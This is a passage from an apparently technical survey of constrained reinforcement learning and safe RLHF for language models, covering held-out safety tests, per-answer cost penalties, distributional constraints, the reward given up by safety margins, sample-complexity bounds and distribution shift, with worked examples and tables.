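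The Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the failure rate, given no failures in 30 trials, is about 9.5% at 95% confidence, just under the allowed 10%. The bound assumes independent trials, but these were not fully independent because they drew on the same pool of data. All 30 candidates passed the test, so the experiment did not show whether the test would reject a bad model. An experiment that included candidates close to the limit would be more informative, because the test might reject some of them.

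A second experiment compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF on Llama 3.2 3B at limits of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed −9 and −12. Each method had only one run per limit, and a method that aims for the limit itself can easily land slightly above it. Safe RLHF with a somewhat stricter limit might have done as well, so this comparison is better evidence about the training margin than about the test.

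Chittepu and colleagues also asked GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4, to compare the answers of the two methods on 100 unseen prompts.

| Model | Criterion | HC-RLHF better | Tie | Safe RLHF better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Harmlessness | 46 | 25 | 29 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Helpfulness | 55 | 15 | 30 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Harmlessness | 49 | 18 | 33 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Helpfulness | 57 | 14 | 29 |

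The leads in harmlessness are about as large as chance could plausibly produce with 100 prompts. The leads in helpfulness are clearer but harder to explain, because a stricter limit cannot raise the best reward a model could reach. Some other difference in training may be responsible.

### An average score is not a share of harmful answers

Suppose that the cost model is perfect, that harmful answers have positive costs, and that a language model's answers cost −10 in 80% of cases and 5 in the other 20%. The average is −7 and the standard deviation is 6. With 4,000 test prompts, the upper bound is about −6.9, which is below a limit of 0, so the language model passes even though one in five of its answers is harmful.

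With these two costs, the pessimistic training limit allows up to about 42% of answers to be harmful, and the test allows up to about 65%. More test prompts would not change this.

The costs of a trained model's answers can vary enough for this to matter. In *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024) trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 under an average-cost limit of 0, using a method that replaces reinforcement learning with a simpler fit to preference data. Their best model had an average cost of −0.58 and a standard deviation of 16.70. If its costs were normally distributed, about 49% of its answers would have a positive cost. A model with those figures would typically pass the HC-RLHF test on 4,000 prompts, with a bound of about −0.24.

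Another problem with HC-RLHF is that its cost scale has no fixed zero point. The cost model learns from comparisons alone, without the safe and harmful labels that Dai and colleagues used. Adding 10 to every cost would leave all the predicted comparisons unchanged, so the data do not determine which costs are positive. An average cost below zero therefore does not correspond to any particular level of harm unless someone calibrates the scale.

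The t-test is also only approximate, and a few extreme costs could make it unreliable. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't rely on an approximation, but it requires a known range of costs. If costs lie between −40 and 40, its allowance for error is about 1.4, compared with 0.2 for the t-test at a standard deviation of 10. Neither allowance covers errors in the cost model itself, and both assume that the prompts in deployment resemble those in the test, which is often false.

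The same test prompts could support a more useful statement if people labelled each of the 4,000 answers as safe or harmful, because the test could then bound the share of harmful answers directly. If 98 answers (2.45%) were harmful, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound at 90% confidence would be about 2.8%. This bounds $\delta$ with a stated $\eta$, but it requires 4,000 human judgements. A classifier could label the answers with less human work, but the bound would then apply to the share of answers that the classifier labels harmful.

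Even that bound covers all types of harm combined. A type of harm that occurs in one answer in 10,000 would be missing from about two thirds of such tests.

### Penalising each harmful answer

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call the underlying problem "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. If a model's answers to two prompts have costs of −10 and 5, the average of −2.5 satisfies the limit. A Lagrangian method then lowers its multiplier, which reduces the penalty on the harmful second answer.

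Their method, RePO, replaces each cost with its positive part, $\max(c,0)$, so that very safe answers can no longer offset harmful ones. In the example, the costs become 0 and 5, and their average of 2.5 exceeds the limit. In each batch, safe answers train the model only to be more helpful, while harmful answers train it on a weighted mix of reward and cost. The weight on cost never falls, and it rises with the average positive part up to a fixed maximum.

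The average positive part of the cost is zero only if the model practically never gives a harmful answer. A language model that samples freely gives almost every possible text some probability, so training can bring this average close to zero without reaching it. By Markov's inequality, a small average limits how often costs are high. An average of 0.05, for example, means that at most 5% of answers have a cost of 1 or more, but it does not limit how many have a cost just above zero.

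The table shows the results for two starting models. The cost model and GPT-4 judged mostly different prompts, which may explain part of the gap between their columns.

| Starting model | Method | Average cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
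| Llama 3.2 3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

On Alpaca-7B, the average costs are close, but the share of answers above the limit is less than half as large with RePO, as expected if the positive part prevents safe answers from offsetting unsafe ones. On Llama 3.2 3B, RePO's average cost is also much lower, so a stricter limit on the average might have achieved some of the improvement. On both models, GPT-4 still judged more than a quarter of RePO's answers unsafe. RePO includes no test before release and gives no confidence level.

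### Certifiable Safe RLHF

In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) changed the cost model to a classifier that scores a prompt and answer between 0 (safe) and 1 (harmful). They found that the Safe RLHF cost model reacted to words such as "dangerous" even in refusals, so they included harmless answers with alarming words among their 2,500 labelled training examples.

They also argue that comparisons can outweigh the safety labels. Five answers per prompt give ten comparisons but only five labels, and in their example this imbalance raises a safe answer's cost above zero. But the example fixes the cost of an even safer answer at −0.9. If that cost can also fall, the model can satisfy both the comparison and the labels by giving both answers negative costs, so the problem is less inevitable than they suggest.

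The 0-to-1 scale has an advantage for safety limits because it limits how much a very safe answer, which scores 0, can offset a harmful one. If the classifier is well calibrated, the average score also equals the share of harmful answers.

Training maximises

$$J_R-\lambda\max(0,\,J_C-b),$$

where $J_R$ is the average reward, $J_C$ the average score, $b$ the limit and $\lambda$ a fixed weight. In contrast to RePO, the positive part applies to the average rather than to each answer. The theorem states that the best policy for this objective exceeds the limit by at most $\varepsilon$ if $\lambda\ge R_{\max}/\varepsilon$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward. The proof assumes that rewards are never negative. If they can be, the weight has to be twice as large.

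With rewards between −10 and 10, keeping the excess below 0.01 would require a weight of 2,000. One experiment used a weight of 30, for which the theorem allows an excess of up to 0.67 on a scale that ends at 1. The theorem also assumes that training finds the best policy, and it uses no test data. The word "certifiable" therefore describes an ideal optimum and may not apply to a particular trained model.

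Pandit and colleagues measured how well the classifier agrees with people. The classifier marked 898 of the trained model's answers to 1,000 random prompts as safe, but human experts judged 56 of those 898, or about 6%, to be unsafe. Any guarantee stated in terms of the classifier's scores is subject to errors of this size.

On 120 new jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request to get past a model's safeguards, the classifier rated 14 answers from the new method's model unsafe, compared with 98 from Safe RLHF. This test is biased towards the new method because the same classifier had guided its training. The new method had a smaller but more convincing lead in human comparisons on 1,172 prompts, where judges found its answer less harmful 677 times and more harmful 455 times.

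### Comparing whole distributions

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, March 2026) considers the whole distribution of costs instead of only the average. Its method, RAD, aims for stochastic dominance over the reference model, which means that for every cost level, the new model's costs exceed that level no more often than the reference model's do. Dominance covers the tail as well as the average. Because it compares two models on the same scale, the cost model's zero point doesn't matter.

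Full dominance is hard to train for, so RAD uses a substitute. Let $Q(u)$ be the cost that a share $u$ of the new model's answers stay at or below, and $Q_{\text{ref}}(u)$ the same for the reference model. The constraint is

$$\int_0^1\max\big(0,\;Q_{\text{ref}}(u)-Q(u)\big)\,du\ \ge\ \kappa ,$$

with $\kappa=10$ in the experiments. The integral adds up the improvements and ignores every part of the distribution that gets worse. Suppose a model lowers the cost by 12 in the best 90% of the distribution and raises it by 50 in the worst tenth. The improvements add up to 10.8, so it satisfies the constraint, although its worst answers are far more harmful than before.

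In this basic form, the constraint is weaker than a limit on the average. Any model that lowers the average cost by 10 satisfies it, but so does the model in the example, which lowers the average by only 5.8. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that satisfying the constraint does not by itself guarantee dominance, but argue that the ignored part usually shrinks towards zero during training.

Weighted versions count improvements in the upper part of the cost distribution more heavily. One puts all the weight on the highest costs, as CVaR does. In tests on Qwen2.5-3B with three training runs each, the cost model rated 97% of that version's answers safe, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF and 55% for the reference model. Four other weightings reached 94% to 96%. The unweighted version, at 92%, and a version that targets a single quantile, at 88%, scored below Safe RLHF.

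The CVaR version had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF but a lower cost in the tail, as its weighting was designed to produce. On HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts that none of the models had trained on, GPT-4o mini judged the CVaR version more harmless in 28.6% of comparisons and Safe RLHF more harmless in 24.9%. Results varied by 7 to 8 percentage points between training runs, so this difference is too small to mean much. A version with exponentially increasing weights had a larger lead over Safe RLHF, 28.0% to 19.9%.

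Even true dominance would be a modest guarantee here. The cost model rated 45% of the reference model's answers harmful, so a model that dominates the reference model could still give harmful answers up to 45% of the time. RAD also has no held-out safety test. But the HC-RLHF proof holds for a candidate from any training method, so an engineer could train a model with RAD or RePO and then use a held-out test on labelled answers to bound how often it causes harm.

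### Selecting answers after training

Pandit and colleagues apply caution when the model answers. They generate ten candidate answers to a prompt and return the one with the highest reward after subtracting a penalty for any score above the limit. If at least one candidate is within the limit and the penalty is large enough, the returned answer's score exceeds the limit by at most $\varepsilon$. This bound applies to each answer, which none of the training constraints guarantee.

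It is still a bound on the classifier's score, and it fails if all ten candidates are harmful, which is most likely for the prompts that matter most. Choosing among ten candidates also favours answers whose harm the classifier underestimates, much as a policy exploits a cost critic's errors. In the experiments, over 90% of answers were safe with this selection, compared with about 60% for Safe RLHF.

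Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, use a similar selection to enforce the average-cost limit without retraining the model. They score each candidate by $r-\lambda c$, where $r$ is the predicted reward and $c$ the predicted cost. In the ideal version of the method, average cost can only fall or stay the same as $\lambda$ rises, so a simple search on a small set of prompts finds the $\lambda$ that just meets the limit. They prove that the estimated $\lambda$ is close to the right one if this set is large enough. The limit still applies to the average over prompts, so a single answer can exceed it.

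All of these methods score one complete answer to one prompt, and Dai and colleagues leave multi-turn conversations to future work. An agent that sends emails, runs code or makes purchases takes many actions in a row, and each may change what the next can damage. None of the guarantees above bounds the risk of a single action, and even a small risk per action can add up to a large one over a long task.

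The held-out test could still apply to an agent if each sample were a whole task, with a cost of 1 if any action in it caused harm. As in the simulator tests, 459 tasks without harm would then give 99% confidence that at least 99% of similar tasks are safe. The engineer would need a reliable way to recognise harm in a long record of actions, and a test environment where failures do no damage.

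## How much reward the caution gives up

A stricter limit removes policies without adding any, so it can only lower the agent's best achievable reward. A short argument bounds this loss.

### Mixing in a safe policy

Suppose that the best policy within the budget $b$ has an average reward of $R^\star$, and that a strictly safe policy has an average cost of $c_0$ and an average reward of $R_0$. Before each episode, the agent picks one of the two at random, choosing the safe policy with probability $\alpha$, and follows it to the end. The average cost of this mixture is at most

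$$(1-\alpha)\,b+\alpha\,c_0=b-\alpha\,(b-c_0).$$

To meet a margin $m$, the agent can set $\alpha=m/(b-c_0)$. The mixture then earns $\alpha(R^\star-R_0)$ less than the best policy. The best policy under the tightened budget earns at least as much as the mixture, so

$$\text{reward lost}\ \le\ \frac{m}{b-c_0}\,\big(R^\star-R_0\big).$$

Suppose the budget is 25 and the margin is 5. The best policy within the budget has a cost of 25 and a reward of 100, and a safe policy has a cost of 5 and a reward of 20. Choosing the safe policy with probability $\alpha = 5/(25 - 5) = 1/4$ and the best policy otherwise gives an average cost of 20 and an average reward of 80, so the margin lowers the reward by at most 20.

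*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu et al.) applies this argument to the policy with the lowest cost, which is below the budget by the slack $\zeta$. An episode of $H$ steps earns at most $H$ in that setting, so the reward lost per episode is at most $mH/\zeta$.

A mixture lowers the average cost, but the episodes that follow the best policy are as risky as before. If that policy goes over budget in 20% of its episodes and the safe policy never does, the mixture still goes over in 15%. Reducing this to 5% by mixing alone requires $\alpha=3/4$, which lowers the average reward to 40.

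Mixing also widens the spread of costs, which matters if the margin was computed from the standard deviation. If episode costs have a standard deviation of 3 under each policy, the mixture's standard deviation is about 9.2, because some episodes cost around 5 and others around 25. Cantelli's inequality would then require a margin of about 40, more than the whole budget. The mixing bound therefore limits the reward lost to a cut in the average budget, but not the reward lost to a chance constraint.

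A similar argument applies to pessimistic cost estimates. *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints* (2020) uses a proof that mixes the best policy with the safe one, giving the best policy as large a share as the pessimistic estimate allows. Suppose the best policy's true cost is 25, its estimate is too high by $u$, and the agent knows the safe policy's cost exactly. The best policy's share can then be $20/(20+u)$. With $u=5$, the share is 80% and the loss is at most 16. This is less than the 20 for a uniform margin of 5, because the extra cost is added only to the uncertain policy. With $u=20$, the loss can reach 40. Kitamura and colleagues use a version that also allows for uncertainty about the safe policy.

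### The price of a unit of budget

The actual loss can be well below the mixing bound if some policy offers a better trade-off between reward and cost than the safest one. Suppose a delivery robot has three policies: a cautious one with a cost of 5 and a reward of 20, a moderate one with 15 and 80, and a bold one with 35 and 120. With a budget of 25, it does best by choosing the moderate and bold policies with equal probability, for an average reward of 100. With a budget of 20, it uses the moderate policy three times out of four and the bold one otherwise, for an average reward of 90.

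| Budget after tightening | Best average reward | Reward lost | Mixing bound, using the cautious policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90 | 10 | 20 |
| 15 | 80 | 20 | 40 |
| 10 | 50 | 50 | 60 |
| 5 | 20 | 80 | 80 |
| Below 5 | No policy qualifies | | |

Lowering the limit from 25 to 15 loses 2 units of reward per unit of budget, and lowering it from 15 to 5 loses 6 per unit. The agent gives up its least rewarding risks first, so each further cut loses at least as much as the one before. This pattern is general. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the best reward is a concave function of the limit. Their proof also relies on mixing, since any mixture of two policies has the same average reward and cost as some single policy.

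The Lagrange multiplier at the solution equals this local price, which is 2 at a budget of 25 and 6 at a budget of 10. The multiplier is also called the shadow price, which *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) defines as the value of one additional unit of the constrained resource. *CLAUSE* (2025) applies the idea to language-model agents that answer questions from a knowledge graph under limits on time, text and graph size. Its multiplier on the time limit is the accuracy the agents would gain if they could take one more step on average.

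The multiplier also gives a quick estimate of how much reward a margin will lose. *Faster Algorithm and Sharper Analysis for Constrained Markov Decision Process* (2021) includes an inequality showing that the loss is at least the multiplier before the cut times the margin. For a budget cut from 25 to 10, this lower bound is $2\times15=30$, and the actual loss is 50. The multiplier after the cut gives an upper bound, here $6\times15=90$. *Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints* (2020) extends the upper bound to several budgets tightened at once. The loss is then at most the largest margin times the range of rewards divided by the slack. These results use the multiplier at the solution. During an unfinished training run, the multiplier may still be oscillating and is a much less reliable guide.

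The same ratio, $H/(b-c_0)$, determines how large the reward bonus must be in OptPess-LP. Liu and colleagues (2021) set it to $1+4H/(b-c_0)$ times the cost bonus, which is 21 times in the earlier example with 10 steps and a gap of 2.

### When the margin exceeds the slack

The robot's cautious policy has an average cost of 5, and none of its other policies has a lower one. Using Markov's inequality to keep violations to at most 5% requires an average cost of at most 1.25. This takes a margin of 23.75, but the slack is only 20, so no policy qualifies and the robot cannot use this method.

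In this case, a Lagrangian training run continues without an error, because every fixed multiplier still has a best policy. The average cost never falls to 1.25, so the multiplier keeps rising and pushes the robot towards the cautious policy. The robot ends up with a reward of 20 instead of 100, and its average cost still exceeds the limit used in training.

The cautious policy may still be safe enough. If its episodes always cost close to 5, it never exceeds the real budget of 25, and a simulation test could show with high confidence that violations are rare. A policy that earns more reward, such as the moderate one, might also pass the test.

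### The price in data

Caution also increases the amount of data an agent needs. Researchers distinguish two goals, both of which limit average cost and must be met with a stated confidence. Under relaxed feasibility, the returned policy's reward must be within $\varepsilon$ of the best, and its cost may exceed the budget by up to $\varepsilon$. Under strict feasibility, the reward requirement is the same, but the cost must not exceed the budget.

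Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, worked out the amount of data for each goal. They assume $S$ states, $A$ actions, a discount factor $\gamma$, and a simulator that can start from any state and action. Rewards and costs lie between 0 and 1 per step. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the number of simulated steps is

$$\text{relaxed: }\ \frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2},\qquad\qquad \text{strict: }\ \frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^5\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}.$$

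The relaxed figure equals the known minimum for learning with no constraint, so a limit that permits a small excess requires almost no extra data. For strict feasibility, Vaswani and colleagues proved a matching lower bound, so no algorithm can do substantially better on the hardest problems.

Strict feasibility therefore requires $1/\big((1-\gamma)\zeta\big)^2$ times as much data as relaxed feasibility. The largest possible discounted cost is $1/(1-\gamma)$, so this factor depends on the slack $\zeta$ as a share of that maximum. The factor is 100 for a share of 10% and 10,000 for a share of 1%. With 10 states, 4 actions, $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon=1$, relaxed feasibility takes about 40 million steps, ignoring constant factors. Strict feasibility takes about 4 billion steps with a slack of 10 and 400 billion with a slack of 1.

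The mixing bound explains this factor. An error in the cost estimates requires a margin of about the same size, and in this setting a margin $m$ can reduce reward by up to $m/\big((1-\gamma)\zeta\big)$. To keep the loss below $\varepsilon$, the agent must estimate costs to within about $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)\zeta$, and the data required grows with the inverse square of that tolerance. In the example with rewards of 100 and 20, each unit of margin can reduce reward by up to 4. Limiting the loss to 1 requires a margin of 0.25 or less, which takes about 16 times as much data as estimating costs to within 1.

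Vaswani and colleagues use the same algorithm for relaxed and strict feasibility and change only the limit. They loosen it by $3\varepsilon/8$ for relaxed feasibility, so that estimation error does not exclude the best policy, and tighten it by $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)\zeta/20$ for strict feasibility. The agent does not need to know the slack $\zeta$ in advance, because it can use extra samples to estimate $\zeta$ to within a factor of two.

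Later work found the same division in other settings. Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos (2025) studied $d$ constraints at once in *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints*. With three constraints, their relaxed bound is 3 times as large as with one, and their strict bound is 27 times as large. This cubic growth may be avoidable, since they cite an earlier algorithm whose bound grows only in proportion to $d$, but with an extra factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma=0.99$, the newer formula gives a smaller value when there are fewer than ten constraints.

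Wei, Li and Yang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*, studied systems that run indefinitely without discounting. Their bounds depend on the sum, written $W$ here, of the time a policy may need to settle into its long-run behaviour and a measure of how much the starting state matters. Their lower bound for strict feasibility matches the upper bound for algorithms that sample every state and action equally often.

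For agents that learn from whole episodes instead of a simulator, Liu and colleagues found that requiring strict feasibility multiplies the number of episodes needed by $(H/\zeta)^2$, where $H$ is the number of steps per episode and $\zeta$ is the slack. With 10 steps and a slack of 2, the agent needs 25 times as many episodes.

| Setting | Small excess allowed | No excess allowed |
|---|---|---|
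| Discounted, one constraint (Vaswani and colleagues) | $SA/\big((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2\big)$ | $SA/\big((1-\gamma)^5\varepsilon^2\zeta^2\big)$ |
| Discounted, $d$ constraints (Buckley and colleagues) | $dSA/\big((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2\big)$ | $d^3SA/\big((1-\gamma)^5\varepsilon^2\zeta^2\big)$ |
| Long-run average (Wei and colleagues) | $SAW/\varepsilon^2$ | $SAW/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$ |
| Online, in episodes (Liu and colleagues) | $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ | $SAH^5/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$ |

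All these bounds grow with the number of states. Tian, Yang and Szepesvári (2024), in *Confident Natural Policy Gradient for Local Planning in $q_{\pi}$-realizable Constrained MDPs*, removed that dependence by assuming that future reward and cost are linear functions of a fixed list of features. Their algorithm can also meet the limit strictly, but the data it needs grows like $1/\varepsilon^3$, so halving the error $\varepsilon$ takes eight times as much data instead of four.

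Sometimes the agent has to learn the limit itself from noisy observations. For this case, *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (2025) proves that a pessimistic estimate of the limit lowers the bound on violations but raises the bound on lost reward. A parameter between 0 and 1 blends the pessimistic and optimistic estimates, but the theorems cover only the two extremes.

### Why measured losses can be small or negative

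In theory a margin never raises the best reward, but experiments sometimes show no loss, or even a gain. One reason is that the limit may not have been restricting the agent. If the most rewarding policy has a cost of 18 and the budget is 25, the multiplier is zero and a margin of up to 7 doesn't reduce the reward.

Another reason is that the theory compares the best possible policies, while experiments compare the policies that training produced. A change that makes training steadier, such as CAL's squared penalty, can raise reward by more than the margin lowers it. This may also explain HC-RLHF's lead over Safe RLHF in helpfulness.

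Poor training can also make caution appear to reduce reward more than it does. In the experiments of *SB-TRPO* (2025), a simulated car earned reward for driving in circles, but two standard algorithms did not fully learn this and drove back and forth near the centre. On another task, they avoided the area where the car could earn reward. With longer training on a third task, the paper's own method improved both reward and safety, so the earlier policy had not reached the point where more safety must reduce reward.

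*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives further evidence that low reward in a safe policy can be a training problem. Its method combined high reward with almost no cost in 11 environments, with the highest average cost at 0.03 over 1,500 test episodes per environment. The comparison methods often broke the limit, and one learned to walk backwards on a robot task. These results do not measure the reward lost to the constraint because nobody knows the best reward possible within it.

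The baseline may also earn part of its reward by breaking the limit. If the delivery robot's baseline trains against a budget of 25 but ends up with a cost of 35, it earns 120. A robot that trains against 20 and meets that limit earns 90. The measured loss is 30, but only 10 of that comes from the margin. The baseline earned the other 20 by exceeding its budget.

*Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints* tests its method in a simulated communication network. The agent had to save energy by transmitting as little as possible while keeping the average queue of waiting packets below a limit. In some tests, a standard actor-critic algorithm lost less reward than the paper's method but exceeded the queue limit by much more.

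A low cost can be misleading too. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that agents trained with some methods kept costs low by staying in safe places and never finishing the task. Evaluations should therefore report success rates along with reward and cost.

### Reported losses side by side

The table collects results from earlier sections.

| Method and task | Reported change | Compared with |
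|---|---|---|
| Back-offs, bioreactor with a known model | 2.4% less product | A policy that broke a limit in about half its runs |
| Back-offs, bioreactor model learned from eight episodes | 10.5% less product | A policy that broke a limit in about three quarters of its runs |
| Back-offs from model variance, lutein production | About 8% lower objective | A plan that met the limits in 5% to 7% of runs |
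| WCSAC with a limit on the worst tenth | Reward of −0.43 instead of 0.27 | A Lagrangian method that limits only the mean |
| SteinGate, PointGoal1 | Reward of 9.8 instead of 19.2 in episodes within budget | CPO, which went over budget in 74% of episodes |
| HC-RLHF, Llama 3.2 3B | More helpful in 55 comparisons, less in 30 | Safe RLHF, which trains without the margin |

These figures can't be used to rank the methods, because the baselines broke their limits to very different degrees and the cautious policies were designed for different kinds of safety. The slack also differs between tasks and is mostly unknown, so the same margin could reduce reward only slightly on one task and be impossible to meet on another.

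Even percentages are hard to compare, because the zero point of a reward is often arbitrary. A drop from 100 to 90 is a loss of 10%, but if every episode earned an extra 900, the same drop would be 1%. Some rewards, such as a quantity of product, have a natural zero, but rewards in navigation tasks can be negative. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a constant to the rewards during training because its theory requires nonnegative rewards.

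*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) combines reward and safety in one number, the percentage fall in cost for each 1% fall in reward relative to an unconstrained agent. This ratio depends on the same arbitrary zero and becomes enormous when reward hardly changes. It also does not take the budget into account, so a method that cuts cost from 200 to 100 while losing 1% of its reward scores 50 even if the budget is 25, a quarter of its remaining cost.

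*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* instead compares rewards only among methods that meet the cost limit. This removes the advantage of breaking the limit, but a method with an average cost of 24 is still compared with one with an average cost of 5. To isolate the reward lost to a margin, researchers could train the same algorithm at several budgets and plot reward against measured cost, or against the measured violation probability if the aim is a chance constraint.

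## What happens when deployment differs from training

Every guarantee so far applies only to episodes like those that produced the training or test data. A difference between those episodes and the ones in deployment is called a distribution shift. For example, a warehouse robot trained on dry floors may later encounter a wet one, or a language model may receive prompts written to make it misbehave.

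### How far the violation probability can rise

Take a fixed policy, and let $P$ be the distribution of its episodes in testing and $Q$ the distribution in deployment. Their total variation distance $d$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to any event. Going over budget is one such event, so

$$Q(C>b)\le P(C>b)+d\le\delta+d .$$

If 1% of test episodes go over budget and $d$ is 0.05, up to 6% may do so in deployment. The rate reaches 6% if the shift pushes another 5% of all episodes over budget. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves a bound of this form for a different task, deciding when an optimisation program can stop early. The shift adds to the failure probability but does not change the confidence error $\eta$, because the test data still come from the old distribution.

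Another bound uses likelihood ratios. If no episode is more than $w$ times as likely in deployment as in testing, the over-budget episodes together are also at most $w$ times as likely, so the violation probability in deployment is at most $w\delta$. With $w=5$, a 1% violation probability in testing can rise to at most 5% in deployment.

The two bounds lead to very different margins. If at most 5% of deployed episodes may go over budget, the engineer can test against a limit of 1% when $w=5$. When $d=0.05$, the violation probability in testing would have to be exactly zero, which no finite number of test runs can show.

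The average cost can also rise, by up to $d$ times the largest possible episode cost. For episodes of 1,000 steps with a cost of at most 1 per step, a $d$ of 0.05 allows a rise of 50, which is twice the budget of 25.

Engineers rarely know $d$ or $w$, since both describe whole episodes in a setting they haven't seen. Small changes per step also add up. If the probabilities of the next state shift by 0.001 in total variation at every step, the general bound on $d$ reaches 1 after 1,000 steps and is no longer informative. A likelihood ratio of 1.01 per step can compound to about 21,000 over the same 1,000 steps. If deployment can produce even one type of episode that never occurs in testing, $w$ is infinite.

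Many papers assume a limit on how much deployment can differ from training. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023) gives a guarantee that holds if a measure of the difference between the training and deployment distributions stays below a known number. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022) also assumes a bound, and lists possible causes of shift: sampling errors, strategic responses to the policy, chance, and reuse in a new setting.

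A less demanding approach compares only the costs of episodes in simulation and reality. For each cost threshold, *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (2023) considers how much higher the share of episodes at or below that threshold is in simulation than in reality, and it uses the largest such gap. This gap is at most $d$ and can replace it in the bound. Measuring the gap takes real episodes, though, and an engineer with enough of them could estimate the real violation probability directly.

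### New starting states and prompts

A policy can meet unfamiliar situations even when its actions have the same effects as in training. *BOKBO (Best of K Bad Options)* (2026) tests a rule that lets a robot abstain when the actions it is considering look too risky, which is meant to keep violations at or below 5%. The median violation rate was 2.7% under the original conditions, 3.8% with a subset of the objects, and 4.4% when the test moved from one set of tasks to another. Outside the calibrated noise range, it rose to 8.7% at a noise level of 0.25 and 11.2% at 0.30. The suggested remedy is to calibrate on a slightly wider range of noise than the robot is expected to meet. This widens the calibration conditions instead of tightening the cost budget, and it only helps with conditions that are varied during calibration.

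Held-out tests for language models rely on the mix of prompts staying the same. If a share $p$ of deployed prompts comes from a new source, $d$ is at most $p$, so here the engineer may be able to estimate $d$. In the earlier jailbreak test, the classifier rated about 82% of the Safe RLHF model's answers unsafe. If a model had that rate on jailbreaks and a 1% rate on ordinary prompts, and one prompt in 20 were a jailbreak, about 5% of its answers would be unsafe. For an attacker who sends only jailbreaks, the rate would be 82%. Even that rate is not stable, because attackers keep looking for prompts that work better.

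When the mix of known groups changes between training and deployment, an engineer can reweight the test. *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (2022) describes such a method by Giguere and colleagues, built on the Seldonian framework. The method uses each group's share in deployment, given as an exact figure or a range, to compute an upper confidence bound for the new setting. If the bound is too high, the method returns no model.

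Suppose 0.5% of answers to general questions and 4% of answers to medical questions are harmful. If 5% of test questions are medical, the overall rate is about 0.7%. If the medical share in deployment can be as high as 60%, the overall rate can reach 2.6%. This calculation is valid only if the groups are the right ones and the harm rate within each group stays the same. Jailbreaks violate both conditions, because they are a new group and attackers choose them because they produce harmful answers.

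### Changed dynamics

The same action can also have different consequences in deployment. In the earlier braking example, a car at 20 metres per second needed 40 metres to stop. If a wet road cuts its braking from 5 to 4 metres per second squared, it needs 50 metres, and a policy that waits to brake until the last moment that is safe on a dry road will crash.

In *SPiDR* (2025), Yarden As, Chengrui Qu and colleagues measured the effect on a remote-controlled race car and a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. They trained policies in simulators whose physical properties varied from run to run, a standard technique called domain randomisation. These policies stayed within the average-cost limit in simulation but far exceeded it on the real machines.

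The real machine may differ from all the simulators, and domain randomisation limits only the average cost across them. If a policy has a cost of 5 on dry floors and 45 on wet ones, and the two are equally common in simulation, its average of 25 meets the budget, although the policy far exceeds it whenever the floor is wet.

The paper bounds the gap between simulation and reality by

$$J_C^{\text{real}}\le J_C^{\text{sim}}+\frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}[D],$$

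where $D$ is the distance between the simulated and real distributions of the next state, and $L$ limits how quickly expected future cost changes as the state changes. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $L=10$, an average mismatch of 0.01 can add 9.9 to the discounted cost.

Computing $D$ requires data from the real machine. SPiDR therefore predicts each next state with several randomised simulators and adds a multiple of the variance of their predictions to the cost. Policies trained this way met the limit on both machines, and the Go1 completed every trial without falling. A rival method with its default settings followed commands in 12% of trials and fell in the rest. Each policy had five trials on the car and ten on the Go1, so the violation probability remains uncertain. Even 50 trials without a fall would only show, with 95% confidence, that the risk of falling is below about 6%.

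The theorem requires the added cost to be at least as large as the effect of the real mismatch. If every simulator leaves out the same effect, such as play in the steering, their predictions can agree and still be wrong. In one test of this kind, a simulated race, the training simulator left out effects present in the test simulator, yet SPiDR still met the limit, the only method compared that did. The variance can apparently make up for some omissions, but the theorem doesn't identify which ones.

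### Constraints over a set of possible dynamics

A robust constrained decision process replaces the average over simulators with the worst case:

$$\max_{P\in\mathcal{U}}\ \mathbb{E}_{P,\pi}[C]\le b .$$

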